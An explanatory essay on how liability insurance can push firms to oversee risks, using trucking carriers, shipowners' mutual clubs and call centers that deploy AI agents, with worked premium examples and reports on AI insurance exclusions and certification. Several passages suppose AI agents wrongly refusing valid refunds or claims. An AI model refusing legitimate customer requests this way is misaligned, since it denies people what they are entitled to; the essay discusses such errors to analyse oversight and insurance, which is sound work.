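A small carrier that could never pay for a $5 million crash can usually afford a yearly insurance premium. If the law makes it buy enough cover, and the insurer charges careless carriers more, poor oversight costs the carrier money every year, whether or not it crashes. Insurance can therefore influence judgment-proof firms, which have little to fear from a lawsuit. But insurance can also make oversight worse, because a firm with full cover loses less when something goes wrong.

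### How a premium can pay for monitoring

When a law or a client requires a firm to have insurance, an insurer underwrites the firm by assessing its risk, deciding whether to cover it and setting a price. Firms that can show good oversight pay less. As claims come in, the insurer learns which kinds of oversight prevent losses, and it improves the questions it asks and the prices it sets.

In the earlier trucking example, monitoring costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million crash from 1% to 0.4%. Suppose the carrier has no assets to lose, and its insurer can see whether the carrier monitors its trucks and charges a premium equal to the expected payout.

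| Cover the carrier must buy | Premium without monitoring | Premium with monitoring | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | $7,500 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| $2.2 million | $22,000 | $8,800 | $13,200 |
| $3.7 million | $37,000 | $14,800 | $22,200 |
| $5 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Monitoring pays for itself in the last two rows. With $5 million of cover, a careful carrier spends $40,000 a year on monitoring and insurance together, and a careless one spends $50,000. If each drives a million miles a year, the careful carrier's costs are one cent a mile lower. Without insurance, the careful carrier's costs would be two cents a mile higher, which is the cost of the monitoring.

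Thin margins make such discounts more attractive. A 10% discount on the average premium would have more than doubled what truckload carriers earned per mile in 2025.

But a premium reflects only the harm that somebody can claim for. Suppose a call center with a million cases a year pays damages for 5% of the harm its agents do. Targeted review would cost $60,000 but lower even a perfectly accurate premium by only $42,000, so the call center would still skip it. If a firm can already pay its damages, insurance can pass on the incentive that liability creates, but it can't make up for lawsuits that customers never bring.

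### How the incentive gets lost

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. If the same call center paid for 20% of the harm, targeted review would save it $168,000 in damages, so it would spend the $60,000 on review. But if an insurer covered all its damages for a premium that stays the same whether or not it reviews, review would no longer save it anything, and it could dismiss its reviewers.

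Insurers can limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. This works less well for firms with little money. For a deductible alone to justify $20,000 of monitoring, the carrier in the example would have to pay the first $3.3 million of a crash claim.

Insurers could instead base premiums on how careful each customer is, but checking that costs money. Suppose half of all carriers monitor their trucks and each carrier buys $750,000 of cover. An insurer that doesn't audit its customers can charge everyone $5,250, the average expected payout. An insurer that does can offer careful customers a lower price only if each audit costs less than $2,250. With $5 million of cover, that limit rises to $15,000. So when the required cover is low, insurers may do better by offering quick quotes than by checking safety.

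*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes much the same problem among cyber insurers. In 2012 the US government hoped that these insurers would find out which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Most instead based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They send long questionnaires about security but seldom test the answers, and a company can truthfully report that it uses a safeguard even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because a proper assessment is expensive and insurers competing for a growing market will tend to skip it. A call center could also truthfully tell its insurer that a person approves every refund decision, even if that person spends only two seconds on each one.

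Insurers also need enough claims to tell whether monitoring reduces crashes. A thousand monitored carriers in the example would have about four large crashes a year instead of ten, so an insurer could see the benefit within a year or two. An insurer with a hundred such carriers would need ten years or more. For AI agents, even two years may be too long, since the firm will probably have replaced the model by then. Small errors are common enough to provide data quickly, but few lead to claims.

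Some insurers may prefer not to collect the data. Schwarcz and Wolff note that cyber insurers may avoid detailed records of incidents because people suing their customers could obtain them.

### Whether insurers make good regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, contend that private insurers could give firms better incentives than government does. Good regulation requires information about how people behave and which precautions work, and insurers have advantages in collecting it. They also have a financial reason to get it right. In a shorter version from the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that government regulators are not paid for performance.

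History offers some support. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 and that its codes became the basis of American building law. Car insurers later funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

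In their reply, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers try to counteract the moral hazard they create, but doubt that insurers usually do much more. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the failures that skeptics cite, in which insurers underpriced risk to gain customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability.

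The two sides disagree more about how often insurers reduce harm than about whether they can. Trout proposes comparing the care firms take with insurance to the care they would take without it. Insurance helps only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. It can help most where firms have the weakest other incentives to take care, especially in rare disasters that harm strangers. Insurers can add less when losses are small and fall on customers, because the market already gives firms some reason to be careful.

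Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI agents, but the distinction is useful. An insurer could do the most good with accidents like a crash between a driverless truck and a motorist, but could do little about errors like a wrongly refused refund, even though the market doesn't discourage those well either.

The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a normal business practice. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require it but see little overall improvement in security. Insurers may be able to spread a simple safeguard that they can easily check, yet still be unable to tell whether a company is well protected. For AI agents, a similar safeguard might be a program that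 blocks refunds above a set amount. An insurer would find it much harder to verify that people were reviewing the agents' work attentively.

### Trucking's insurance minimum

American trucking has had compulsory insurance for decades, so it is a good test of the theory. Since 1985, most carriers of general freight between states have needed at least $750,000 of liability cover. In a February 2026 report to Congress, FMCSA, the trucking safety regulator, calculated that the minimum would now be about $2.2 million if it had kept up with general inflation and $3.7 million if it had kept up with medical costs. In the earlier table, monitoring is worth buying at $3.7 million but not at $2.2 million.

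FMCSA also cites a median of $51 million for nuclear verdicts against companies in 2024, up from $21 million in 2020. Nuclear verdicts are usually defined as jury awards of $10 million or more. The 49 awards in 2024 came from many industries, so the median is a poor guide to what a serious truck crash costs.

The owner-operators' association, OOIDA, opposes a higher minimum. Its *Minimum Financial Responsibility Requirements* argues that only 0.06% of crashes cost more than $750,000 and that the average crash costs about $18,000. It also reports that 98% of carriers subject to the minimum already have at least $1 million of cover because the market demands it. OOIDA argues that higher premiums would drive out small firms with experienced drivers and make the roads less safe.

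The association is right that very few crashes cost more than the minimum insurance covers. Its figures rely on a federal study more than a decade old, but FMCSA still cites the study's finding that the share was below 1%. But those few crashes can account for much of the total cost. The Trucking Alliance, a group of companies that wants a higher minimum, collected 8,692 settlements from its members between 2005 and 2011. If every member had carried only $750,000 of cover, 42% of the money they owed would have exceeded their insurance. Small carriers also have the least reason to guard against these crashes, because they can't pay what their insurance doesn't cover.

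If 98% of carriers already hold $1 million, raising the minimum to that level would cost the industry little and change little. Raising it to $3.7 million would be expensive. Premiums for coverage above the first layer rose 34% to 45% between 2021 and 2024, according to an ATRI report summarized in BriefGlance's *Trucking Insurance Costs Surge Despite Crash Rate Decline*. But every carrier would have to pay, so over time shippers would bear most of the cost.

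FMCSA told Congress that it couldn't properly judge whether the minimum is adequate, because many lawsuits end in confidential settlements and insurers keep their data private. Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* (2026) reports that the agency had tried and failed to get claims data, both by using its legal powers and by asking insurers to volunteer it. Large insurers may therefore have learned a great deal from 40 years of trucking claims without regulators or smaller insurers benefiting.

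Industry-wide premiums do not closely follow the industry's safety record. ATRI found that liability premiums rose 18.6% from 2021 to 2024, mainly because claims became more expensive, even though crash rates fell 2.6%. A carrier that improved its safety in those years could easily have seen its premiums rise. It may still have paid less than a careless rival, and that difference is what gives it a reason to be safe, but a manager who sees only the rising bill may conclude that safety doesn't save money.

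ATRI also found that fleets that kept more of the risk themselves had lower combined liability losses. This could be because insurance makes firms less careful, or because fleets that know they are safe choose larger deductibles.

### Carriers that insurers assess first

Compulsory insurance doesn't guarantee that anyone checks a trucking company's safety. No federal or state law requires an insurer to look at the company's record before issuing a policy, according to FreightWaves. Some insurers inspect trucks and read driver files, while others issue policies online within minutes.

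A study of 314,078 carriers suggests that it matters whether insurers assess carriers before covering them. The study, described in FreightWaves' *Raising the trucking insurance minimum is overdue*, matched federal insurance filings with safety records. In five of the six size groups, carriers whose insurers had assessed them first had better safety records than those whose insurers had not. Across all sizes, inspections that found several kinds of violation at once were about eight percentage points more common among unassessed carriers.

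The original is a working paper that appears to come from Tea Technologies, a data business built by Rob Carpenter, who also wrote the FreightWaves article. Carpenter sells data to insurers, so a law requiring them to check carriers' records would probably benefit his business.

Selection could explain all of the correlation the study found. Even if underwriting had no effect on how anyone drives or maintains a truck, insurers that read safety records would turn away the worst carriers, and those carriers would buy from insurers that don't check them. Carriers also sort themselves by the policies they choose. FreightWaves' *Inside the Shadow Market* observes that the buyers of carefully assessed policies, which cost more, tend to be carriers with good records.

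One result in the working paper is harder to explain by selection alone. Among carriers that insurers had assessed, the gap between those that had done badly in roadside checks of their drivers and those that had done well was 6.6 percentage points a year later. Among the rest, it was 9.7 points. Insurers may have pressed their worse customers to improve. But a carrier that passes an insurer's assessment and then has a bad year may just have been unlucky, and would have recovered anyway. A better test would follow similar carriers in states that began requiring assessments and in states that did not.

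Even if assessment only sorts carriers by risk and doesn't make them more careful, it could make the roads safer by keeping the worst ones from getting insurance, but only if every insurer refuses them. Carpenter proposes requiring insurers to review a carrier's federal safety data and document their decision before issuing any policy. Such a rule would stop insurers from issuing policies instantly, but an insurer could comply by filing the data and accepting the carrier anyway.

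Knight-Swift, one of the largest US trucking companies, ran a program called Iron Insurance that offered affordable cover to small carriers if they installed cameras, shared their driving-hours data and had their drivers' hair tested for drugs. The program lost about $125 million in 2023, based on the quarterly figures in FreightWaves' *The Iron Insurance Disaster*. Claims had grown more frequent and severe, and struggling carriers had stopped paying their premiums. Knight-Swift closed the program in 2024.

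Carpenter, who wrote that article too, blames managers who had the data but did not use it to decide whom to insure. He has no inside evidence of this, and the collapse in freight rates might have sunk even a well-run program. Still, requiring cameras wasn't enough. An insurer that required call centers to log every AI agent's decisions would need people or software to read the logs, and it would have to be willing to lose customers over what it found.

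### Shipowners' mutual insurers

Most shipowners buy liability insurance from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which the insured shipowners own. The 12 clubs in the main international group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. This insurance pays for oil spills, injured crew, damaged docks and similar losses.

Members share one another's losses. Each owner pays a yearly contribution based on its ships and claims record, and if claims are higher than expected, the club can ask all its members for more. The clubs also share large claims. A club pays roughly the first $10 million of a claim, the other clubs contribute to the next portion, and outside insurers cover much of the rest.

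An owner that pays 1% of a club's contributions therefore loses about $50,000 when another member has a $5 million accident. That loss is too small to make the owner inspect its rival's ships, but the club can inspect them on behalf of all its members. Clubs send surveyors to ships they are worried about, often older ones. They can require repairs by a deadline, restrict cover until the owner completes them, or refuse to insure the ship.

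Refusal of cover is a serious threat because few owners can trade normally without insurance. International conventions require proof of cover for certain kinds of pollution, and CSIS notes that nearly all major oil terminals demand P&I insurance before a tanker can dock. When the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's oil exports fell sharply. Some owners, such as those in the shadow fleet, will do without proper insurance if they can find ports and customers that accept their ships anyway.

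Member ownership alone doesn't make an insurer strict. Trucking also has member-owned insurers, called risk retention groups, and members of these groups had the worst safety records in the study of 314,078 carriers. The groups may have ended up with carriers that ordinary insurers had rejected.

The shipping clubs have two protections against this. Because they share large claims, each has a reason to object if another accepts dangerous ships. Under their agreement, a club that takes over a ship from another club also normally can't charge less in the first year than the old club would have, so an owner gains less by looking for an insurer that asks fewer questions. This limit on price competition may also keep prices higher than necessary, and European regulators have investigated the arrangement more than once.

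It is hard to say how many accidents the clubs prevent. Well-run ships are more likely to be in a good club, so a simple comparison of accident rates would have the same selection problem as the trucking study.

### Insurance for AI agents' errors

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers generally accepted that the policies covered it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI" and compares it to the early 2000s, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers hadn't priced into premiums. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

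They have begun to do the same with AI. In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard American policy wording introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI is wide enough to include an agent built on a language model.

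These forms matter less for trucking and call centers, because general liability policies normally leave truck crashes to separate motor insurance and don't usually cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused refund. A call center would claim on its professional liability policy instead. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for that kind of policy, among others. The exclusion applies to claims over a company's use of AI and its AI policies and procedures, so it would probably apply to claims that the company had failed to oversee its AI agents.

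More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, CSIS reports, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. In July, an executive who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

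An AI exclusion can improve oversight at a firm with plenty of money, because the firm has to pay for its agents' errors itself. It does little to improve oversight at a firm with few assets, and that firm's victims lose their best chance of compensation. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton 2026) that many firms have lost cover without realizing it and that most have not bought AI policies to replace it.

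A small market for AI insurance has developed alongside the exclusions. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the standard covers testing by outsiders, monitoring and human review, among other things.

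In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company to get an insurance policy based on the standard. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) explains that traditional insurers back the policy, which covers financial losses from leaked data and from false statements by the agents.

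ElevenLabs builds agents that other firms deploy, so the tests are good evidence of how well the product resists attacks but much weaker evidence of how carefully a particular call center watches it. Companies can also meet some of the standard's safety requirements with documents alone. The case shows that a builder will accept testing in return for insurance, but it is still unclear whether any deploying firm has hired or kept reviewers because of a policy.

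Among other insurers, CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, that Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool it evaluated itself, and that Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Munich Re's approach is the most thorough, but an insurer couldn't afford to study every small call center's AI agent that closely. Beazley's is cheaper but has the same weakness that Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber-insurance questionnaires.

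These specialty policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is more than enough for the call center in the worked example, whose agents cause $1.5 million of harm a year without review, but it would cover less than a tenth of the $604 million verdict in the Dallas trucking case.

The price of a policy affects oversight only if it changes with the customer's behavior. Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October, could make such pricing cheap. It plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Because Harbor would already see the agents' actions, it wouldn't need to rely on a questionnaire, and it would pay for the errors its monitoring missed. Knight-Swift's cameras gave it a similar advantage, though, and Harbor will face the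 same temptation to sign up customers first and examine the data later.

### When one fault hits many insured firms

Insurance works best when customers have their losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 call centers, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. About ten will claim in a typical year, and $20 million would cover every claim in all but one or two years in a thousand.

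Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI agent, and there is a 1% chance per year that a fault in it causes the loss at all of them. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion to be able to pay. If keeping money in reserve costs 8% a year, the price per call center rises from about $10,800 to about $89,000. A call center that handles a million cases at a margin of 20 cents each would spend almost half its profit on insurance.

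Real customers would use several models, and a fault might affect only some of their work. But there are few leading models. CSIS warns that the failure of one could cause thousands of losses among otherwise unrelated companies, and that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which a badly adjusted AI inspection system approves a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

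Insurers can protect themselves by limiting what they pay for any one fault. If the insurer in the example capped its total payout at $100 million, each call center would recover only a tenth of its loss. Insurers could also exclude such events, and some executives told Claims Journal they were discussing this. Either way, the firms and their customers would bear most of the harm when a widely used agent failed.

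The agent's builder may not be able to pay either. OpenAI's insurance reportedly covers only about $300 million, according to CSIS, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Even if a builder can pay, its contracts with customers often limit what it owes.

CSIS therefore recommends a federal backstop for the largest AI losses, modeled on American nuclear insurance. Each nuclear operator buys private cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, much as shipping clubs share claims. Trout similarly proposes a law requiring the companies that build the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer that they own together. A company then couldn't switch to an insurer that asked fewer questions, but a sole insurer would also have less reason to keep its prices down or improve its methods.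 A government promise to pay for the largest losses would give firms and their insurers less reason to prevent them.

An insurer can also spot a shared fault that a single firm might miss. One call center that notices its agent refusing valid claims may assume that it wrote its instructions badly. An insurer that hears the same thing from 20 customers in a morning can tell the other 980 to switch the agent off. If they do so before any harm occurs, the loss in the example falls from $1 billion to $20 million. For this to work, the policy would have to require customers to report faults within hours, and customers would need enough oversight to notice them. They might also hesitate to report faults if the record could be used against them in court. CSIS suggests a national database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's safety reporting system, which gives pilots some protection from penalties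 when they report their own mistakes.
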